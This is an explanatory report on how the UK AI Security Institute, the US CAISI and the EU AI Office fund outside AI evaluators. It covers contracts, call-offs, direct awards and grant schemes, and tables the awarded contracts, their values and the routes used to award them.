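# Government contracts, grants and tenders as income for outside AI evaluators

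## Who pays outside testers of AI models, and by what means

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests on their own products, and governments run them too. A small number of nonprofits, university groups and specialist firms also test models they did not build, or write tests for others to run. These organisations are usually called evaluators.

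Outside evaluators get part of their income from public money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a US government testing centre best known as CAISI, and the European Commission's AI Office pay evaluators or work with them. These bodies use quite different legal documents, and the choice of document largely determines who chooses the research question, who keeps the finished test and whether the evaluator is paid.

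Much of an evaluator's work is building tests and test environments. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A script checks the string, so the test can run hundreds of times without a human marker. AISI bought a set of these tests in December 2024, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government site for contract notices, and wanted each one to isolate a single skill that a cyber-attacker would need. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without one, are slower and more expensive because they require participants and a control group. Other evaluators build cyber ranges (simulated networks for an AI system to attack) or specialise in elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of, sometimes by training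 it further. Another notice on Contracts Finder (2025) lists specialists in uplift studies, cyber ranges and elicitation among the suppliers AISI hoped to meet at an industry day.

### Why an institute buys tests when it can write them

It's not obvious why AISI pays outside testers, since it has its own scientists and writes many of its own tests. Its free software for running evaluations, Inspect, also has users in several other national institutes.

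The UK's AISI uses outside testers partly because specialists are scarce and it needs each of them only some of the time. Its parent department, the science and technology department DSIT, listed the fields it wanted covered in a planning notice on Find Tender, *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025). They include chemistry, biology, cyber misuse, criminology, persuasion, autonomous systems and the supply of survey participants. DSIT gave an indicative value of £19.5 million over three years for the purchasing arrangement it was then considering. Hardly any organisation would have enough work to keep a chemist, a criminologist and a recruiter of survey panels busy all year. Civil-service pay may also be a reason, though less than one would guess, since *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people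 into government on salaries below the private sector's.

Speed is another reason to buy evaluations from outside. AISI set up a fund for outside evaluations in 2024, and wrote in a notice on Contracts Finder (2025) that it needed them "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". To move quickly, it hired a firm to administer the fund, on a £2.3 million contract lasting just over five months. Hiring and training permanent staff would have taken most of that time.

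The third reason people give for buying tests from outside, separation from the developers, is weaker than it looks. A model can score well on a test because it met the questions during training. Evaluators therefore keep some tests private, and these are useful only while developers have not seen them. That is a good reason for governments to own tests that developers did not write, but it gives them little reason to buy those tests from outside. AISI's own staff can also keep tests secret, every extra supplier adds people who know the questions, and a supplier may have a developer among its other clients. Buying from outside can add a second opinion on the institute itself, which has some value where a government has its own stake in the result.

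Buying tests also takes staff time, because someone inside the institute has to write the specification, read the bids and check that the finished tests measure what they should. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset, warn against overstretching them, and give "becoming a research funder" as an example of what AISI should avoid. AISI already awards grants, so this advice conflicts with its existing practice.

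### Three public bodies with unequal powers

The UK government established AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of DSIT, so its contracts list DSIT as the buyer. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the work would not change. The January 2025 planning notice, issued under the old name, gives him some support because it already included a call for suppliers on criminal misuse. However, it also covered work on the "wider societal impacts" of AI, and an evaluator in that field would do well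 to check whether AISI still wants it.

AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over models, so it relies on voluntary agreements for access before release. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, put the interruption at 17 days, though British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* he also warned against assuming that any such arrangement is permanent. Evaluators that build tests for AISI can keep working through an interruption, but those hired to probe unreleased models cannot. Funding is less of a worry for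 now, since the government announced a further £120 million for AISI on 24 October, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. It is unclear how much of that will reach outside suppliers.

CAISI has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* emphasised the removal of "Safety". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred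 term for AI in general. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described this usage as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art, which had until then meant a system well beyond human ability. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the centre deals only with such systems. Most documents in circulation still use CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that bear on national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and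 that developers frequently supplied versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, pointed out that no statute sets out CAISI's duties and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to act on its findings. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its role into law. The Commerce Department does have enforcement powers, and in 2026 it used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision. CAISI also has little money for buying tests. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

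The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, inside its digital-policy department, to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many uses, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's paperwork leaves compliance in doubt, or when the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it on the Commission's behalf. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the power to fine was to start in August 2026.

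An evaluator working for the AI Office could in principle have legal backing to test a model against the developer's wishes, which neither AISI nor CAISI can offer. But a test used for enforcement has to withstand challenges from the developer's lawyers, a harder standard than being useful to researchers.

### The instruments

Governments can pay outside testers through contracts or grants. Under a contract, a government buys a defined service or product. In August 2024, for instance, DSIT advertised for a supplier of chemical and biological tests in Find Tender's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024). A grant funds a project that the recipient proposes, with conditions attached, but the government doesn't buy anything. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its Challenge Fund has offered researchers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, normally payable at the end.

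UK law distinguishes contracts from grants by whether the arrangement is meant to be profitable. The UK government's *Guidance on Covered Procurement* explains that the Procurement Act 2023 is aimed at contracts "made with profit in mind" and leaves out arrangements that merely compensate or support. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, an arrangement is unlikely to count as a public contract if a public body only reimburses the cost of something in the public good, but probably does count if the body pays for a service it needs, with a margin for the supplier. Lawyers often draft grants in the form of contracts, so a document's title does not settle which it is. An evaluator can make a profit on a contract, while a grant generally covers costs at best. Above a certain value, the buyer must also normally run a competition for a contract, and a losing bidder can challenge it if the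 buyer broke the rules. The Act gives rejected grant applicants no such remedy.

In July 2025 DSIT awarded Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, a contract for work on cyber and autonomous capabilities after receiving 18 bids, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). This was a call-off, meaning a single contract under a purchasing arrangement that has already admitted its suppliers. The arrangement was a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of approved suppliers that newcomers can join at any time. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the Government Commercial Agency (GCA), the UK's central purchasing body, describes how it works. The buyer filters the list by what it needs, then invites every matching supplier to bid against a detailed specification. The filtered list lapses after two working days, since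 new suppliers may have joined. Evaluators that have never applied to join the list are not invited to bid.

Two of the instruments are American. A basic ordering agreement sets terms for future orders without guaranteeing any. For example, NIST might agree on prices and data-handling rules with a cybersecurity firm, order one batch of tests months later, and never order again. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a federal agency and an outside body share staff, equipment and expertise, but the agency pays its partner no money. A nonprofit might contribute a new test, for instance, and CAISI the computing power and engineers to run it. CAISI's partnership with the nonprofit OpenMined, which Edwards dates to March 2026, may or may not be a CRADA, but it illustrates the kind of work involved. The two are working out how to evaluate AI systems while keeping data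 confidential.

Some tenders are divided into lots, which bidders can win separately. The AI Office's €9.08 million tender for technical help on AI safety has six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover particular risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control, and one covers software for running the tests. A small evaluator can therefore bid only on the risk it knows. It can also work as a subcontractor, paid by the main contractor for part of the work. For example, a consultancy that wins an uplift study might pay a university laboratory to recruit and supervise the participants.

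| Instrument | Who chooses the question | Who owns the result | Does money reach the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The buyer, in its specification | Whoever the contract names, often the buyer | Yes, a price that can include profit |
| Call-off | The buyer, in a specification sent to listed suppliers | Depends on the terms of the supplier list and the order | Yes, as above |
| Grant | The applicant, within the funder's priorities | Usually the recipient, with rights of use for the funder | Yes, usually costs only and often in arrears |
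| Basic ordering agreement | The agency, order by order | Depends on the clauses in each order | Only if an order follows |
| CRADA | Both sides, in a joint work plan | Usually each side keeps what its own staff invent | No |
| Tender in lots | The buyer, lot by lot | Whoever the contract names, often the buyer | Yes, for each lot won |
| Subcontract | The main contractor, inside the buyer's specification | Usually passes up to the main contractor or the buyer | Yes, from the main contractor |

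The ownership column shows only the usual pattern, which negotiation can change. The column on who chooses is more reliable, but a loose specification can leave much of the choice to the supplier in practice, and a grant-maker can strongly influence what an applicant proposes. AISI, for example, assigns shortlisted Challenge Fund applicants a member of its staff to work on the proposal with them.

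### What government money competes with

Evaluators have two other main sources of income. Philanthropic foundations make grants, often for an organisation's general work, which leaves it free to choose its own questions but dependent on the tastes of a few donors. Developers pay evaluators to test their models, or give them access and computing credits, and the worry is that the customer is also the subject of the test. New rules could increase this second source of income. A US draft bill that Transformer describes, the Great American AI Act, would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to act on the auditor's advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK's national accreditation service to certify testing firms, partly so that they can win private contracts. An evaluator that signs an unpaid CRADA has to pay its staff from one of these sources or from a contract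 with another government.

### The order of decisions

An evaluator that wants public money first has to find it, through notice sites and supplier lists in the UK, market notices and direct approaches in the US, or a single large tender at the AI Office. It then decides whether to bid. Next it has to work out what an award is worth, since the ceiling value in a notice is only the most that the buyer may spend, and late payment can force a small nonprofit to close. After that the two sides agree on the research, which under a contract mostly means settling how much of the buyer's specification is open to discussion. The last issue is what the evaluator may publish about the work, when, and who can stop it.

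An evaluator that cares about publishing should first read the clauses that govern it, which are often public before anyone bids. GCA, for example, posts the schedules on commercially sensitive information, security and secret matters next to the joining instructions for its AI list.

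## Winning a contract from the UK AI Security Institute

How DSIT buys for AISI determines whether an outside evaluator hears about the work in time to bid. DSIT occasionally advertises a contract openly. More often it holds a call-off competition among suppliers on the government's AI list, RM6200, and evaluators outside it find out only after the contract is awarded. It also makes direct awards, choosing a supplier without a competition.

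### Finding the notices

The government has two free sites for contract notices. Find a Tender carries the larger contracts and Contracts Finder has mostly carried smaller ones, though DSIT has posted some AISI awards on both.

AISI's contracts are hard to find on either site. The buyer is usually listed as "DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial", a purchasing team that DSIT shares with the energy department. Stotles, a company that collects public tenders, lists an early AISI research contract under the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in 2023. Some titles are even less helpful. DSIT (2024) titled a contract for biology tests "235084", its price in pounds. DSIT (2025) titled a contract for recruiting study participants "5000000", and DSIT (2025) titled a review of AISI's methods "Justification".

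A search for "AI evaluation" would miss all of these. It works better to search the descriptions for "AISI" and the institute's old name, and to filter by the procurement codes for research services, 73000000 and 73110000. That search would still miss the review of AISI's methods, which DSIT filed under computer services.

### Bidding in an open tender

In an open tender, any organisation can submit a full bid by the deadline without joining a list first. DSIT used this route for the chemical and biological tests it advertised in August 2024. The notice on Find a Tender gave bidders a month to submit through Jaggaer, the department's online bidding system, and required offers to stay open for three months. DSIT then took almost five months to sign. Deloitte, one of three bidders, won the contract in February 2025 for £950,000, exactly DSIT's estimate, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025).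 The contract required Deloitte to write questions and marking schemes, supply human experts as a baseline and for grading, and support AISI's uplift studies.

An evaluator can read the full specification before spending anything on a bid. However, a small organisation has to keep the right people available for months while it waits, and DSIT accepts no liability for bidding costs and reserves the right to award nothing. Bidders should also put their questions through Jaggaer, because DSIT gives no legal weight to anything they learn elsewhere, including from scientists at AISI.

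DSIT didn't explain why it advertised this contract when it had bought similar biology work through RM6200 a month earlier. It may have wanted bids from chemistry laboratories that would have no reason to join a list of AI suppliers.

### Joining the approved list

GCA, the government's purchasing agency, runs RM6200. Its predecessor, Crown Commercial Service, wrote the joining rules and set them out in full in *Dynamic Purchasing System (DPS) Needs*.

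An applicant first needs a DUNS number, an identifier issued by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. It then registers on the government's Supplier Registration Service and fills in a standard questionnaire, followed by a second one specific to AI services. It can't go back and change its standard answers once it has started the second questionnaire. The agency rejects applicants that lack any of the following:

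- employer's liability insurance of at least £5 million
- public liability insurance and professional indemnity insurance of at least £1 million each
- an equality and diversity policy
- Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic IT security.

The next step is a credit check, which applicants pass with a Dun & Bradstreet score of 35 or more. New nonprofits may have no score, in which case the agency can ask for two years of audited accounts, a cash-flow forecast with a letter from the bank, or other evidence that the applicant is solvent. If the agency still considers the risk too high, the applicant can offer a guarantor. Several small evaluators can apply together, but each must pass the credit check.

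Evaluators should join before they have a particular contract in mind, because one that applies only after hearing of a competition will probably be too late. The applicant and the agency have up to 15 working days to resolve any query about an application, while a buyer can give listed suppliers as little as ten days to submit a bid.

The choice of service categories matters almost as much. Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer Needs* sorts suppliers by type of engagement, type of AI, medical use and sector. The types of AI include data and analytics, virtual assistants and chatbots, but there is no category for testing AI models. Buyers invite only the suppliers that match all their filters, so an evaluator that selects too few categories may never be invited, although the rules forbid it to select services it can't deliver. Evaluators may want to ask DSIT's commercial team which filters it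 uses for AISI. Suppliers can change their categories later, but they must then be assessed again.

Membership doesn't guarantee any work. The supplier also pays the agency 1% of everything it invoices, or £50,000 on a fully spent £5 million contract, and may not publicise an award without written consent. Applications are still open. The Crown Commercial Service's *Dynamic Purchasing System* registration page now has an end date of 23 February 2029, as GCA has extended the list since Crown Commercial Service's *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2024) gave a deadline of 4 November 2026.

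### Competing for a call-off

DSIT doesn't have to advertise a call-off. When it bought a set of automated biology and chemistry benchmarks through RM6200 in 2024, it published only the result, with the explanation "no opportunity notice required" (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Four suppliers bid, and Deloitte won the £400,000 contract. DSIT published the notice on 2 July, the day it signed the contract.

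Call-offs can move fast. Bids for a study of the risks that advanced AI poses to critical national infrastructure closed on 5 December 2025. DSIT chose RAND Europe, a research institute, two weeks later, and the contract started on 5 January, according to DSIT (2026). This speed suits evaluators with staff ready to start and shortens the wait for losing bidders, but it's harder on a small team that has to write its first government bid in a fortnight.

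Besides RM6200, DSIT has used RM6126, a list for research services, to buy a laboratory-based uplift study. The supplier had to run a randomised trial in which people with varying knowledge of biology attempted a laboratory task with the help of a Google-based search, a language model or a human expert. Intelapp's *Human Uplift Studies*, a commercial copy of the award notice, gives the contract's value as £210,281. Evaluators that run experiments on people have good reason to join both lists.

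### The cyber and autonomy contract

The largest testing contract DSIT has published for AISI is the July 2025 call-off with Rethink Priorities. Find a Tender lists 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, which in Britain generally means those with fewer than 250 staff. Rethink Priorities, which also falls in this category, bid alone.

DSIT scored the bids out of 100, with 70 points for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value, meaning wider benefits such as training or a more diverse AI workforce. The notice doesn't include the formula for price. A common method gives the cheapest bid full marks and the others proportionally fewer, so a bid 25% more expensive than the cheapest would get 20 ÷ 1.25 = 16 points. The bidder could make up the four lost points by scoring about six percentage points higher on quality, since each percentage point of quality is worth 0.7 points.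 Under these weights, it's rarely worth replacing good researchers with cheaper ones. A bidder that scored nothing on social value would need a quality score about 14 percentage points higher to compensate.

DSIT's notice lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million for the contract's value and a total of £5 million, with no reason for the difference. The higher figure might include a possible extension, or DSIT might have enlarged the work after seeing the bids. The notice has no start or end date, but contracts under RM6200 can last four years at most, so this one could run until the middle of 2029.

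It is also unclear who does the testing. DSIT described the work only as "high quality research and evaluations" and named no subcontractors. Rethink Priorities may use its own researchers, hire specialists for the contract, or subcontract some of the technical work. RM6200 requires suppliers to disclose subcontractors that contribute directly to the service, so DSIT should know of any. A cyber evaluator that lost the competition, or never entered it, could reasonably ask Rethink Priorities whether it needs help.

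### Direct award

DSIT can skip the competition when it judges that only one supplier can do the work. It did this when it hired FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, to run biology tests on models equipped with software tools, under a contract titled "235084". Its legal ground was that competition was "absent for technical reasons". The contract was set to run from 5 February to 1 April 2024, starting less than three weeks after the award (DSIT, 2024).

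Pattern Labs, an American security firm, got a direct award in the same month for cyber evaluation and advice on safeguards. DSIT (2024) first valued the contract at £195,434, then amended it to run until 25 April and raised its value by half, to £293,151. In September 2024 the firm began a second AISI contract, worth almost £460,000 according to PublicTechnology, to devise new attacks on AI models and defences against them. PublicTechnology doesn't state how DSIT awarded the second contract. Still, the sequence suggests that a small first contract can be useful, since the firm already knew AISI's staff and systems when it bid for or negotiated the second.

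An evaluator can't apply for a direct award. It can only make sure that AISI knows about its work, for example by attending the industry days and supplier meetings that DSIT announces in its planning notices. A specialist with a method nobody else has is most likely to get one. But the direct awards for evaluation work that DSIT has published are short and fairly small, so an evaluator would be unwise to plan its staffing around them.

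Direct award is more awkward when the work is a review of AISI itself. In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk management, £63,543 to review AISI's methods for assessing risk. An outside review is a good idea, but AISI's own department chose the reviewer without a competition, again citing technical reasons, though several other groups could plausibly have done the job.

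Since the Procurement Act 2023 came into force, buyers have normally had to publish a transparency notice before making a direct award, which gives rivals a chance to object. DSIT published one on 16 June 2026 for Avella Security, which was already supplying AISI with security and programme support, and the award notice followed six days later (DSIT, 2026). Evaluators can set an alert for transparency notices to learn when DSIT plans to award a contract without competition.

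### What AISI has bought

The contracts in this table pay suppliers to test models or to build tests.

| Subject | Supplier | Value | Dates | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation and safeguards advice | Pattern Labs | £293,151 | 1 February to 25 April 2024 | Direct award | DSIT |
| Tool-enabled biology tests | FutureHouse | £235,084 | 5 February to 1 April 2024 | Direct award | DSIT |
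| Biology and chemistry benchmarks | Deloitte | £400,000 | Signed 2 July 2024 | RM6200 call-off, 4 bids | DSIT |
| Laboratory uplift study in biology | Not shown | £210,281 | Not shown | RM6126 call-off | Intelapp |
| New attacks on AI models, and defences | Pattern Labs | Almost £460,000 | Six months from 17 September 2024, with a possible three more | Not reported | PublicTechnology |
| Chemistry and biology tests | Deloitte | £950,000 | Signed 10 February 2025, for 12 months with a possible six more | Open tender, 3 bids | DSIT |
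| Cyber and autonomous capabilities | Rethink Priorities UK | £5,000,000 | Signed 1 July 2025 | RM6200 call-off, 18 bids | Find a Tender |

AISI also buys research to inform its tests, and services to keep them running. Faculty, a London AI company, mapped how attackers might get round the safeguards of commercial AI systems. BidStats' copy of the award, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), values this work at £298,630. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, holds a £3 million contract under which AISI can order research as needed, with a separate statement of work for each piece (DSIT, 2025).

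Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, has a contract as large as the Rethink Priorities one. DSIT expected it to find participants for about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 people for four hours each, or about 16,000 hours in total. DSIT also wanted participants for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 people each. Prolific finds and pays the participants but doesn't test models.

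DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* was for an IT health check (ITHC), a security test of an organisation's own computer systems, though the title sounds like work for a cyber evaluator. The contract was worth £150,000, according to Stotles' *AI Safety Institute*.

| Subject | Supplier | Value | Dates | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI safeguards (research) | Faculty | £298,630 | 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Competition, probably a call-off | BidStats |
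| Research and analysis to order | Frontier Economics | £3,000,000 | 13 January 2025 to 13 January 2027 | Call-off after a two-stage competition | DSIT |
| Recruiting study participants | Prolific | £5,000,000 | Signed 21 August 2025 | RM6200 call-off, 2 bids | DSIT |
| Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | SaferAI | £63,543 | Signed 2 October 2025 | Direct award | DSIT |
| Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | RAND Europe | £348,959 | 5 January to 6 July 2026 | Call-off | DSIT |
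| Security and programme support | Avella Security | Not shown | Award notice 22 June 2026 | Direct award | DSIT |
| Security test of AISI's own systems | Not shown | £150,000 | Not shown | Draw-down contract | Stotles |

The testing contracts total about £7.5 million, and Rethink Priorities accounts for two-thirds of that. The contracts in the second table total almost £8.9 million, of which Prolific and Frontier Economics hold £8 million. Neither list is complete, but on these figures more than half of the money went to work that most evaluators don't do.

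The winners also vary. Deloitte, a general consultancy, won two contracts for chemical and biological tests. Evaluators don't have to be British to sell to AISI, since several suppliers are based in the United States or France.

### The planned framework and the awards of 2026

In January 2025, DSIT was considering a purchasing arrangement for AISI, to be called Frontier AI Research Services. Its notice on Find a Tender scheduled a supplier meeting for 6 February and gave 1 May as the expected tender date. The arrangement would not be divided into lots, so the only spending figure was the overall £19.5 million. DSIT had warned suppliers that it was not obliged to put the arrangement out to tender, and as far as public notices show, it never did.

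DSIT instead kept buying through the existing lists, which it used to award the Rethink Priorities, Prolific and RAND Europe contracts in the second half of 2025. GCA's extension of RM6200 to 2029 also makes a separate framework less urgent. Evaluators can still use the abandoned or delayed plan to see what DSIT expects from them. Suppliers would have had to hold Cyber Essentials and handle material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the government's label for information that needs extra care but isn't secret.

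The 2026 awards add little for evaluators. RAND Europe's contract ran from January to July, and Avella's is for support. The largest related award came from DSIT rather than AISI. It is a four-year, £10.5 million contract with the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 (DSIT, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). According to the award notice, the centre will help create new tools for testing AI systems and research good practice in evaluation, with a focus on highly capable systems. It may compete with private evaluators or become their customer.

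### AISI's budget

AISI has £60 million for 2026/27, down from £66 million the year before. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) kept the budget at £60 million a year until 2029/30 and described this as enough "to maintain current operations", but any inflation would reduce the budget in real terms.

The October 2026 Budget includes an extra £120 million for AISI, but nobody has reported how many years it covers. The Straits Times and TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* give only the total. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would bring AISI's funding to £100 million a year.

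DSIT doesn't publish the share of AISI's budget that goes to outside suppliers, so it can only be roughly estimated from published contracts. The contracts that DSIT signed in the 2025/26 financial year with Rethink Priorities, Prolific, SaferAI and RAND Europe are worth £10.4 million in total, or about 16% of that year's budget. This overstates the year's spending on these four contracts, because some of the work falls in later years and DSIT may not spend the full amounts. But it also leaves out older contracts that were still running, unpublished contracts, and grants and other payments such as those from the Evaluation Sourcing Fund. The true share could be well above or below 16%.

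### What procurement notices leave out

A notice is good evidence that DSIT chose a supplier, and usually of the price it agreed, but it shows little about what happened afterwards. None of the notices for AISI's testing contracts records whether the supplier delivered the tests, whether the tests worked or whether AISI used them. Newer notices may be slightly more informative about performance. For the Centre for AI Measurement, DSIT listed research outputs and social value as performance indicators. The Rethink Priorities notice is on an older form, which has no space for them.

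DSIT disclosed that about 9% of Deloitte's £950,000 contract, or around £85,000, would probably go to another organisation for laboratory studies. Most of the other notices have no entry on subcontracting, but those suppliers may still use subcontractors.

Published contract values and other details can also mislead. The award section for Pattern Labs' first contract still gives the original £195,434, a third below the amended value shown elsewhere on the same page. The £3 million for Frontier Economics is the most AISI can order, and DSIT didn't list the individual orders in the notice. Faculty's contract appears twice on BidStats, with the same dates and order form but different value ranges, so it could be mistaken for two contracts. DSIT described FutureHouse as a small firm on one website but not on the other.

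Some awards are published late or without important details. DSIT published RAND Europe's contract more than three weeks after work was due to begin. Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner* lists an AISI award with a value of £0 and no supplier. UK law also allows buyers to withhold information on national security grounds. Those grounds could easily apply to some of AISI's work, so some contracts may have no public notice.

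The contract is usually more informative than the notice. PublicTechnology had the text of Pattern Labs' second contract, so it could report that the company had to spend the first month agreeing the scope with AISI's researchers and then meet one of them every week. DSIT sometimes attaches a redacted order form to the notice, as it did for Faculty. Where it hasn't, anyone can make a freedom of information request. For the Rethink Priorities contract, the items to request are the order form, the schedule of key subcontractors and the total of invoices paid so far.

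## Applying for UK grants and payments for new tests

AISI has also opened three grant schemes for outside researchers since 2024. Together they are worth about £36 million, nearly five times the total of the published testing contracts. But some of that money comes from companies and charities, and few of the winners that AISI has named test AI models. In the winter of 2024–25 AISI also offered to pay outsiders by the task to build new tests, which is work much closer to what evaluators do.

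### How an application differs from a bid

Grant applicants choose their own question within published priorities, so they have to convince reviewers that it deserves the money. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, reviewers for the Alignment Project, the largest of the three schemes, judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.

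Price matters less in a grant application than in a bid for a contract. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that asking for more money wouldn't hurt their chances if they could justify it.

Outside reviewers come in at different stages in different schemes. For the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the earliest scheme, outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, an expert panel assessed it, and AISI made the final choice. For the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers reviewed the short first-stage forms, so in a scheme like this it helps to write the first form for AISI's scientists. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with one of these scientists, known as a research sponsor. A panel that excluded AISI's researchers assessed the full proposals.

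An Alignment Project grant covers costs such as project staff, computing, software licences, travel, and overheads that directly support the work. AISI won't pay for staff training, or for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. It pays monthly in arrears once the recipient has reported on its milestones, and it doesn't negotiate its funding agreement. Recipients typically have a monthly call with their sponsor and submit a final report. If a project can't be finished, the funders may ask for part of the money back.

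### Systemic AI Safety Grants

The government announced £8.5 million for this scheme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The first phase opened for applications that October with £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. That is consistent with the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s account of 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications and a shortlist of 82, so fewer than one applicant in 15 won a grant.

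The scheme was for research on the risks that arise when society uses AI, for instance in hospitals, financial markets and workplaces. The AI Safety Institute's guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, contrasted this with "model safety", which includes testing models for harmful capabilities. An evaluator that wanted to write a new test of a model's hacking skills would have struggled to fit the call.

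The research councils that ran the review also reserved the right to pick part of the shortlist at random, because they expected many applications. Applicants rejected at that stage therefore can't be sure that reviewers thought their idea was weak.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025. Of the three, it is the closest to evaluators' work because it covered new evaluations as well as research on cyber-attacks and misuse. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total as £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000 or 100 at the minimum of £50,000.

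The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page invited universities and nonprofits from any country, but not companies. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025) incorrectly marked the fund as suitable for small firms and unsuitable for voluntary organisations. Evaluators should rely on AISI's application pack when the two conflict.

AISI originally planned to pay each Challenge Fund grant only when the project ended. About three months after the fund's launch, it switched to monthly payments to help smaller organisations with their cash flow, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. It had received over a hundred applications by then. The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025.

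The UK government said at the launch that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. AISI's pages on the fund don't name any, so outsiders can't tell how many grants it made or whether an evaluator received one.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund this research, with just over £15 million from a group of funders. By 20 February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and 60 projects in eight countries had won grants, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

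The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms these figures and adds that over 800 applications came from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 of them. The 60 funded projects were fewer than one in 13 of all applications but more than half of those shortlisted.

The winners may not have received the full £27 million. AISI described the sum as "available" in February, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes more than £27 million as awarded. If that's right, the average grant was around £450,000, more than twice the maximum in either of the other schemes. Some of the support may be computing credits instead of cash.

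The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Each may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. Before signing, an evaluator that doesn't accept money from AI developers would need to ask which funder will pay its grant.

Companies could apply, but AISI told them to expect investment in exchange for shares, since its grants generally go to universities and nonprofits. UK subsidy law also limits the aid that enterprises, meaning organisations that sell goods or services on a market, can receive. Under AISI's rules, an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in this kind of grant over three financial years. Nonprofits are generally exempt, but one that sells tests to developers should check whether it counts as an enterprise.

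In February, AISI said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer further academic grants.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Size | About £4 million, of £8.5 million announced | £5 million | £27 million, including other funders' money |
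| Award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
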